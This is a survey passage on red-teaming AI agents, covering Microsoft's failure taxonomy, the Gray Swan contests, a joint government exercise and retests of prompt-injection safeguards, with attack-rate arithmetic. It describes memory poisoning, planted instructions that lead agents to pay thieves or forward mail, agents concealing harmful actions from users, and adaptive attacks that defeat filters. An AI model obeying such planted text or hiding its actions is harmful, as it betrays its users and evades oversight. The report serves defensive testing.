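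Some evidence from outside Microsoft supports this. Members of the public at DEF CON also did well with simple stories and role-play, and SC Media mentions real criminals who got past an AI phishing detector with tricks such as stretching a company's logo. The Japanese institute also shares Microsoft's view that security work never ends, and unlike Microsoft, it sells no products whose failures that view could help excuse.

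To address the problem of comparison, Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it would develop more systematic and reproducible methods with the US government, including shared datasets.

### A list of ways that agents fail

The red team's main addition to the 2025 lessons is a list of agent failures. Bryan, Severi and colleagues published the first version, with 27 entries, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025). They call a failure a security failure if it lets somebody steal information, tamper with the system or stop it working, and a safety failure if it harms users or society. They count ten failures as new with agents and 17 as older ones that agents make worse. The list draws on the company's own tests, reviews by other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside developers, according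 to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

Several of the safety failures involve no attacker. In one example, an agent that adds records to a database deletes all the old ones to make room when the database is nearly full. In another, an agent that schedules meetings across the world favours the Americans, so everybody else has to work at awkward hours.

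Bryan and colleagues also tested an email assistant with a memory. They sent it one ordinary-looking email that contained an instruction to forward later messages about the company's code to an outsider. The assistant stored the instruction. Of the next 30 emails, ten were about code, and the assistant forwarded four of those ten. The attack failed in the other six cases only because the assistant hadn't looked at its memory. When the researchers told it to check its memory before every reply, the attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time. The assistant handled unrelated emails normally, so its owner would have had little reason to be suspicious. Ten relevant emails are too few for a precise rate, but the experiment shows that an improvement to an agent can make an attack more likely to succeed, so testers should repeat their attacks after such a change.

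### The 2026 revision

The team published version 2.0 of the taxonomy in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) gives four reasons for the update. Free software for building agents had spread faster than people could secure it. Many developers had adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and researchers had published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had gone into commercial use. The red team had also spent a year testing working agents, whereas it had based much of the first version on expectations.

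It added seven failures:

- **Supply chain compromise:** an outside plug-in or tool description contains instructions that change how the agent behaves.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal.
- **Trust escalation between agents:** one agent claims powers it doesn't have, and another believes it.
- **Visual attacks:** something on the screen, such as text too small for people to read, gives instructions to the agent.
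- **Contamination of a session:** information planted early in a long task distorts later decisions, though no single step looks wrong.
- **Abuse of MCP and plug-ins:** for instance, a malicious server overrides the behaviour of a trusted one.
- **Disclosure of capabilities:** the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask permission.

Testers most consistently exploited a failure already on the 2025 list, in which an attacker gets around the requirement for a person to approve the agent's actions. Sometimes they sent so many requests that the person stopped reading them, and sometimes they split a harmful action into steps that each seemed harmless. In several tests, an outside message led to serious damage without anyone clicking anything after starting the agent. Microsoft now advises developers to base the approval request on the actions the agent is about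 to take rather than on the agent's own description of them, which an attacker may have influenced.

In many of Microsoft's most damaging attacks, the testers first had to learn how the agent worked, and they could often do so just by asking. The sample report in the Japanese trial gave prompt leaking, one form of such disclosure, the lowest possible risk score. That score may be reasonable for a chatbot that only writes text, but a company should raise it when the chatbot gets tools.

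The revision shares a weakness with the 2025 lessons. In its announcement, Microsoft says the year of tests confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others, but not which ones were wrong. It rates the frequency of the failures as "high" or "very high" without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether testers got past human approval in half of the agents or nearly all of them.

All seven additions concern what an attacker could do or learn, so a red team working only from them would have no reminder to consider distressed users. Microsoft addresses some of the harm to ordinary users in a separate Sensitive Interactions Policy, which appears in its 2026 transparency report. The policy requires measures to stop chatbots from acting too much like people and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

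### Turning findings into tests

Red teamers' reports are often used only for the product they concern, although the same attack may work on later products. In May 2026 the company released RAMPART, a free tool that lets engineers turn a red team's findings into tests that run whenever they change an agent. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), security researchers use PyRIT to look for weaknesses in a finished system, while engineers use RAMPART, which is built on PyRIT, as they develop one. RAMPART can also examine which tools the agent used and what resulted, which fills part of the gap that the Cloud Security Alliance found. Its most developed tests are for indirect prompt injection, and it can test harmless situations as well as attacks.

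Engineers can set a pass mark for repeated runs. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80 per cent of them. That would be much too low for a serious action. If an attack works in 20 per cent of runs and each run is independent, an attacker has a 49 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.8³) and an 89 per cent chance in ten. Engineers should set the mark according to the possible damage and the number of tries an attacker could make.

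The second tool, Clarity, takes a team through questions about its design before anyone writes code. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always begin with a design mistake nobody questioned early enough, such as giving an agent a tool without fully working out what could go wrong. The Japanese institute recommends starting early for the same reason.

In July 2026 the company also announced the External Red Team Alliance, which includes gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's tests. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, no internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that the work now needs. The gifts come without conditions, which protects the researchers' independence, but they may be small. NYU (2026) reports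 that its group received $25,000.

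## Testing agents: a dedicated guide, a public contest and a joint government exercise

A successful attack on a chatbot shows up in what it writes, but an agent under attack may send money, delete files or change a password and still write a normal reply. Testers therefore have to check the agent's actions as well as its replies.

Three projects from 2025 dealt with how to test agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* sets out more than 80 tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise.

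### What changes when the system acts

Indirect prompt injection can reach an agent in many more ways because the agent reads emails, web pages, files and tool results. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can try to give the agent instructions, without needing an account.

Memory can carry an attack into later work, as Microsoft found when a single email made an assistant forward messages that arrived afterwards. An agent may also work for weeks without new instructions. Huang (2025), who led the writing of the Alliance's guide, compares a chatbot that summarises research on quantum computing with an agent that watches for a breakthrough and sends an alert when it finds one. Because the agent keeps searching the databases, a false paper planted months later could set off the alert.

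The damage from a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions. The same attack on the same model might empty an account if the assistant can pay any sum to anyone, but if it can only draft payments, no money is lost until someone approves one. The attack's success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the money at risk.

### One planted message, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small shop has an email assistant that can use her calendar and pay invoices of up to £500 without asking her. She tells it to deal with the morning's messages. One of them looks like a reminder from a supplier but contains instructions for the assistant to pay a bill into a new account and add a monthly calendar reminder to pay it again. The testers use an invented mailbox and a fake bank, so no real money moves.

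1. Before the run, the testers write down the model's version, the system prompt, the tools and their limits, the contents of the memory and the owner's exact request. They keep a copy of the planted message and note who could realistically have sent it.
2. The assistant opens the mail. The testers record which messages it read. If it never opened the planted one, the run shows nothing about whether it would have obeyed.
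3. The assistant decides what to do. The testers save any reasoning it displays, which may show whether it took the planted text for an order, recognised the trick or treated the text as an ordinary part of the letter.
4. The assistant calls the payment tool. The testers record the payee, the amount and the tool's response. They distinguish a payment that the assistant never attempted from one that the spending limit blocked, because in the second case the model obeyed the attacker and only the limit saved the shop.
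5. The assistant edits the calendar. The testers compare the calendar, memory and files with their earlier state. Then they start a new session, move the date forward a month and see whether the assistant pays again.
6. The assistant reports to the owner. The testers keep the reply and check whether it mentions the payment and the reminder.
7. Afterwards, the testers check the bank balance, whether any alert went off, and whether somebody with only the logs could trace the payment to the message. They also check whether the assistant dealt properly with the genuine mail, since an assistant that ignores everything is safe from this attack but useless.

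A tester would miss a payment to the thief by grading only the assistant's reply, if the assistant then sent a normal-looking summary, and would miss the reminder left in the calendar after a failed payment by checking only the bank balance.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, but a fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The assistant follows the instruction and leaves the deadline out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user has no reason to look further.

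### The Cloud Security Alliance's guide

The Alliance, an industry association for cloud security, released its guide on 28 May 2025 as a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange. About 50 people contributed to it or reviewed it. The guide is meant for experienced security testers and leaves out threat modelling, risk ranking and detailed fixes. It refers readers to OWASP's 2025 guide for testing models on their own.

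Huang sorts the tests into 12 categories. The questions below apply them to the shop's assistant.

| Category | A question for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Authorization and control hijacking | Will it take orders from somebody with forged credentials? |
| Checker out of the loop | If it exceeds a limit, does the owner hear in time to stop it? |
| Critical system interaction | Can an unsafe command get through to the payment system? |
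| Goal and instruction manipulation | Can a message change what it is trying to do? |
| Hallucination exploitation | Can a vague invoice lead it to invent a payee and then pay? |
| Impact chain and blast radius | If an attacker controls it, what else can the attacker reach? |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Does it believe a false entry in the list of suppliers? |
| Memory and context manipulation | Does a planted instruction survive into the next session? |
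| Multi-agent exploitation | Will it trust another agent that poses as the accountant's? |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Can a flood of long messages run up a huge bill? |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Would anyone notice a tampered calendar plug-in? |
| Untraceability | Can the owner find out afterwards why it paid? |

Each category starts with a short statement of what to test and then divides into five to ten narrower tests. A typical entry has a list of aims and a numbered list of "actionable steps", and some entries add example prompts. In the entry on memory poisoning, one aim is to find out whether the agent checks the contents of its memory before a critical action. The steps are to insert misleading material, give the agent follow-up tasks, and see whether the material still influences it several interactions later.

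The guide's main addition to chatbot testing is checking whether anyone would notice an attack and be able to stop it. Eleven of the 12 categories include a monitoring test, and the twelfth covers tracing actions through the logs. Under "checker out of the loop", testers suppress alerts, delay the human's response and cut the communication channel to see what the agent does next. At the shop, they might switch off the owner's phone to see whether the assistant waits for her approval or pays anyway. The Japan AI Safety Institute, by contrast, lets a red team ask security staff to ignore alerts during the test.

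The guide also covers permissions that should expire. Testers give the agent extra permissions for one task and check whether it still has them afterward. For systems in which one agent manages others, they hide instructions in a subordinate agent's reply and see whether the manager follows them. OWASP's later list of agent risks includes many of the same risks, but the Alliance also suggests steps for testing them.

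Many of those steps tell the tester to "evaluate" or "assess" something without defining what counts as a failure, and the guide doesn't specify how many attempts to make. Some example prompts for the permission tests also lack information needed to score the answer. One asks for temporary administrator rights to install plug-ins, which could be a legitimate request from an administrator but an attack from anyone else. The entry doesn't identify the sender, so testers must first decide who is asking and what that person may do.

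Huang suggests some measures at the end of the guide, such as the share of attacks that succeed, the time to contain a weakness and the number of undetected malicious actions. But Huang considers them outside the guide's scope and leaves teams to agree on their own measures.

The Cloud Security Alliance tried out parts of this guide in its evaluation of PyRIT. PyRIT has no real roles or permissions, so testers must describe them to the model in the conversation. They learn whether the model respects a permission's expiry, but not whether the payment service would enforce it.

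### The contest of spring 2025

Gray Swan held its contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

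The participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the agents' tools were simulated. The goals were to make an agent leak secrets, adopt an objective that broke its rules, produce forbidden content or take a forbidden action. In one scenario, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and human experts from the institute could settle appeals.

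Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of cases, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks through the chat window. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent. Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but a gap this large is a strong reason for testers to plant text in documents and web pages as well as type it into the chat window.

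Zou and colleagues calculated these rates per user session, and the overall figure was 12.7 per cent. The rate per attempt was only about 3.4 per cent (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), presumably because a session could include several attempts. Comparing one contest's rate per session with another's rate per attempt would be badly misleading.

The researchers also tested whether attacks that had worked against one model would work against others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58 per cent of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. So the shop owner might switch to another supplier's model and still have the same weakness, and an attacker could practise on a freely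 available model before trying hers.

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. A single attempt got a model to break the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, and ten attempts did so in nearly all of them for most models. These rates are high partly because every attack in the benchmark had already worked at least once. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the contest, so the contest's rates describe early 2025 and are not a good guide for choosing a product now.

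### Later rounds

Dziemian and colleagues report on a follow-up contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the British and American institutes and several AI companies. It covered only indirect attacks, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide its actions from the user.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
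| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Routes of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Agent had to hide the harm | No | In most scenarios |

In most scenarios in the second contest, a program checked whether the agent had made the exact tool call the attacker wanted, and an AI model scored whether the final reply concealed it. The program could check for an exact match because the organisers had specified the harmful action in advance. Testers at the shop could likewise check for a payment to one particular account.

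Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count only attacks that the agent's reply also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on the reply. Concealment makes an attack harder to discover, but the shop loses the money either way, so a company should ask for the rate of all harmful actions as well as the rate of concealed ones.

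Claude Opus 4.5 looks much less secure when measured by the share of scenarios in which participants broke it. In the main rounds, they did so in 13 of 37, or 35 per cent.

Attacks again transferred unevenly between models. The 44 benchmark attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had worked against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A team with limited time would do well to start with attacks that have worked against a strong model.

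The second contest used different models and scenarios, required concealment and counted attempts, so its lower rates do not show that agents became several times safer during 2025. Its attackers had an unrealistic advantage because they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

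They offer a better comparison by replaying the same attacks on two generations of one product. Of these attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because some of the attacks came from participants who had targeted the older model, and nobody in the contest had attacked the newer one.

Gray Swan has kept the contest going. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In November, Reflection AI and other companies sponsored a three-week contest to attack agent products in commercial use.

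Reflection AI also tested its own model, Beam, in two ways that show how much the results depend on the attacker. The first test used one fixed type of planted instruction on 11 models, including Beam. On one set of tasks, Beam followed the instruction in 3.1 per cent of runs, while the other models' rates ranged from zero to 43.4 per cent. Adding a short policy against following orders in tool results cut Beam's rate to 0.3 per cent.

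For the second test, it hired Gray Swan to attack with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan took 85 recordings of agents at work, chose a point in each where an outsider could plausibly have inserted text, and replayed the task from there. Individual attempts seldom worked, but Shade eventually succeeded in most scenarios. The same difference between success per attempt and success per scenario had appeared a year earlier, in late 2025. However, Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so Shade's results are a poor basis for ranking Beam against others.

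### The joint government exercise

The institutes' international network has published three joint exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026): a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of agents in July 2025. The United States took part in only the first two. The network had not published a fourth exercise by November 2026.

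*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The participants withheld the models' names because they wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank the models.

Singapore's strand used 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with planted instructions. A third group had no attacker. For example, a user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

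The institutes tested a large closed model and a smaller open one as agents. The large model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the small one between 14 and 35 per cent. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers the previous exercise, which tested conversation. Even the lowest pass rate for a category in that exercise was higher than any of these rates. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

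An agent in this strand could fail without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent task or, in tasks without an attacker, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed in some way to carry out about 30 per cent of innocent tasks. The small model's average pass rate was 23 per cent, but the other 77 per cent of its attempts were not necessarily dangerous. Seah and colleagues recommend separate rates for each kind of task, and the shop's testers could likewise count "paid the thief" separately from "failed to pay anyone".

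### Reading the record and checking the judge

The institutes graded the full record of each run, including the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls and the results. The record sometimes showed that an agent had started on a harmful task even though no harm resulted.

It could also show that a pass meant very little. Some agents copied a planted instruction from a web page as if it were ordinary text, perhaps because the attack was unrealistic. Others seemed to know they were in a test. One created a false identity and applied for a US social security number, then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. It isn't clear what that agent would have done with a real application form. More realistic tools would help. The exercise's fake GitHub search, for example, didn't accept the search terms agents normally use on the real site.

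Two other models judged the records, and people then graded them too. One judge disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges rated the request harmless. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders gave it a fail, but some judges passed it because the task was incomplete.

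The judges were usually too lenient, so a company that relied on them would think its agent safer than it was. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the people. A team that wanted to correct its scores for a judge's errors would therefore need to measure those errors separately in each language.

People also disagreed, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues advise settling such questions before the test. They also kept the automated judges' verdicts off the main grading sheets so that the human graders would not simply agree with them.

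### What nine languages added

The exercise found no consistent ranking of languages. English scored slightly higher overall, but only because of the large model. Each language had 156 tasks, each run once, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and small gaps are not meaningful.

The institutes had to translate the agents' tools as well as the requests, and a name could end up in one form in the task and another in the tool. If the shop's testers translate the planted message into Hindi, but the fake bank lists the thief's account only under its English name, the payment fails and the assistant looks safe because of a translation error. The institutes used machine translation for first drafts and had native speakers check the results, but some mistakes still got through.

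The automated judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the agents answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time. A company with Telugu-speaking customers needs people who read Telugu to grade the test, because an automated judge is likely to be least reliable in that language.

### How the settings change the result

In the cybersecurity strand, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested how well agents could attack. They gave two open models a total of 119 puzzles, each solved by breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The strand did not measure the agents' own resistance to attack, but it is useful to red teams because the institutes changed one setting at a time to see what difference it made.

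The choice of puzzles affected the results most, while rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. More randomness in the output made one model perform worse and did not change the other's performance.

The same model also reached its text limit in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder puzzles. Doubling the limit hardly helped, because the model was using the text on approaches that did not work. Somebody who saw only the scores and the limit would have wrongly concluded that the model needed more text.

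Each model attempted each puzzle ten times. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model had mixed results on 45, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. Uncertainty about the overall success rate barely fell after five attempts. Five attempts may be enough to compare averages, but they are far too few to find a rare failure.

Singapore's strand ran each task only once. If its agents varied as much as those in the cybersecurity strand, a second run would have changed many individual verdicts but changed the averages less. A red team that fixed only the weaknesses found in a single run would probably leave others in place.

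### What a guide, a contest and a joint exercise can show

The Alliance's guide would lead the shop's testers to the calendar reminder and the owner's missing alert, which they might otherwise overlook. The guide contains no data on how often agents fail its tests and no evidence that a team using it finds more weaknesses than a team without it.

One successful attack in a contest is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Contests also draw on unusual talent. In the late-2025 contest, the four most widely usable families of attack each came from a single participant, and a small company is unlikely to employ such a person. But contestants concentrate on what wins prizes, and their success rates depend on their skill and persistence as well as on the model. They also attack the organisers' scenarios, so their results don't show whether the shop owner's £500 limit works.

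Gray Swan publicly released its testing kit but only 95 of the contest's attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. It gave the full set to the British and American institutes, and gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on open models. This keeps the most dangerous attacks away from criminals, but it also prevents a company testing a product built on a closed model from freely downloading the attacks most likely to break it.

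The joint exercise was too small to establish how safe any model is. It is valuable because it measured the test's own errors, which contest organisers and companies selling agents have less reason to publicise. It was also the only one of the three projects to compare languages.

The exercise and the first two contests used simulated or specially built environments, so they couldn't show whether a real bank would have stopped the payment. The November 2026 contest is closer to real conditions because its targets are agent products that people already use.

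## Twelve published safeguards retested by adaptive attackers

People who publish a safeguard against jailbreaks or prompt injection usually report an attack success rate, often close to zero. In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked twelve such safeguards again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

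The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs given little computing time. An adaptive attacker learns how the safeguard works and changes each attempt based on which earlier ones failed.

### How the retest worked

The twelve safeguards work in four ways. Three add something to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that its developers tuned against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that use a separate model to look for attacks.

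The last two safeguards depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON flags an attack.

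For each safeguard, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks all repeat a loop of proposing attempts, scoring the results, and revising the best ones. In the search attack, which they used on eight safeguards, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario. For the other four, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress, and on RPO they also tried a gradient-based method. Finally, they held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

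The researchers gave the automated attackers a lot of help. When attacking a filter, for example, the search attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could break these safeguards, and did not try to measure how difficult it was.

### From near zero to near certain

The search attack ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work and encounters planted text meant to make it do something else. The table gives results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark.

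| Safeguard | Fixed attack succeeds (%) | Search attack succeeds (%) | Agent completes ordinary tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5 | 96 | 73 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 |

The other four safeguards did no better. RPO failed against 96 to 98 per cent of attacks, and Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed every time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker got past it in every case.

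The search attack on MELON succeeded more often when it used information about how the defence worked. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios without any such information. When the researchers supplied it, the attack produced instructions that took effect only in the first of MELON's two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

PIGuard blocked the fixed attack completely and resisted the search attack best, but an agent using it completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks. Users would probably switch off a filter that stopped their assistant from handling genuine invoices.

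The results were less one-sided when the agent used GPT-5 Mini. The search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios without a safeguard, but only 47 per cent with Spotlighting and 49 per cent with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based safeguards offer no improvement over an unprotected model, which is hard to reconcile with the Spotlighting figure. They expect a larger budget to raise the success rate, and they ran only one search per scenario although results varied a lot between runs.

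They also left out safeguards that make the agent plan its actions before it reads anything untrusted. Planted text can't add an action to a finished plan, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of these scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks. An assistant can plan in advance to read the morning's messages, but it can't decide which invoices to pay until it has read them. The twelve failures are therefore strong evidence about safeguards that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but much weaker evidence about those that restrict what a fooled model can do.

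### People against programs

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the search attack. Each was broken by at least one person, while the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

The comparison favours people, since many contestants might try a scenario that the program attempted once. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. A company that hires one tester should expect results closer to these than to the group's 100 per cent.

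The contest also shows that the share of successful attempts can be misleading. Against an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent worked with it. The filter is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to fool. The people who attacked the protected version may have been more skilled or had more practice, or fewer of them may have submitted hopeless attempts.

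Nasr and colleagues say that contestants beat every challenge, yet they list success rates of 0.0 per cent for two settings of GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter. Rounding may have hidden a few successes, but readers cannot tell because the number of successes is not printed beside each percentage.

### Retests and newer safeguards in 2026

Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had got past eight safeguards more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Geng, Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise in *PIArena* (2026) with an attacker that needed fewer resources. They had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, rewrite attacks in ten styles and revise the ones that failed. Averaged over 13 sets of tasks, a fixed attack succeeded against PromptGuard 25 per cent of the time and the adaptive one 92 per cent, compared with 22 and 79 per cent against PIGuard and 12 and 45 per cent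 against Data Sentinel.

Two safeguards held up better in that test but lowered the average score for ordinary work. The adaptive attack succeeded 21 per cent of the time against SecAlign++, the training method behind MetaSecAlign, and the score fell from 74 to 58 per cent even when nobody was attacking. Attention Tracker held the attack's success rate to 1 per cent but cut the score to 15 per cent.

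The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Across several safeguards on Qwen3-4B, the average of the highest success rates rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign had looked strongest against the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. That is bad, but well below the rates above 90 per cent in the original retest. Adaptive attackers can be weak or strong, so a tester who only states that the attacks were adaptive leaves out important information about the attacker's strength.

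AI companies now train their models against adaptive attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that practises attacking other models while they learn to resist it. Fewer than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the late-2025 agent contest, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might well have done better. Against an older model in the same scenarios, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human contestants, although Wallace and colleagues warn that people may think of kinds of attack that it would miss.

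*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, shows how much a model's resistance depends on the attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 agents shared notes, could see one another's best attempts, and had up to 320 attempts between them. When three weaker Gemini models were the attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66.

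The attackers only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, and the researchers had switched off the protections around the model, so a complete product may resist attacks better. Still, attacks from the earlier public contests now work less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models. A team that only replayed those attacks could easily conclude that prompt injection was nearly solved.

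*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's filters, which reads each reply in the context of the conversation and saves the check that takes more computing power for suspicious exchanges. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work for many forbidden requests. Finding a trick that works for a single request is useful, but it doesn't show that the filters failed at what they were designed to do.

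### The arithmetic of trying again

The fixed attack in the first retest used one template, while the search attack used up to 800 queries, so some of the rise in the success rate may come from making more attempts.

If *k* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 1 per cent and 100 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

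| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

An attacker who uses a program to send planted emails can easily make 1,000 attempts, so a safeguard that lets 1 per cent of them succeed gives poor protection.

Suppose a team makes *n* attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate reasonably consistent with that result is the *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95 per cent upper bound.

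After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The team needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to bring the bound down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

### Why real attempts don't fit the formulas

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice some goals are easy and others are almost impossible. If every attack achieves one particular goal out of 100 and no attack achieves the other 99, the average success rate is 1 per cent. With 100 attempts at each goal, the first formula predicts that the attacker will achieve 63 goals, but the attacker will achieve only one.

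*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a real case of this. It tested two kinds of attack on GPT-5, one fitted to each task and one meant to work on any task. Their average success rates were almost equal, at 4.5 and 4.7 per cent, so the averages alone would make them look equally dangerous. But the fitted attacks succeeded at least once on about 14 per cent of the tasks, and the general ones on 30 per cent. The fitted attacks worked fairly reliably on a few tasks, while the general ones worked occasionally on many.

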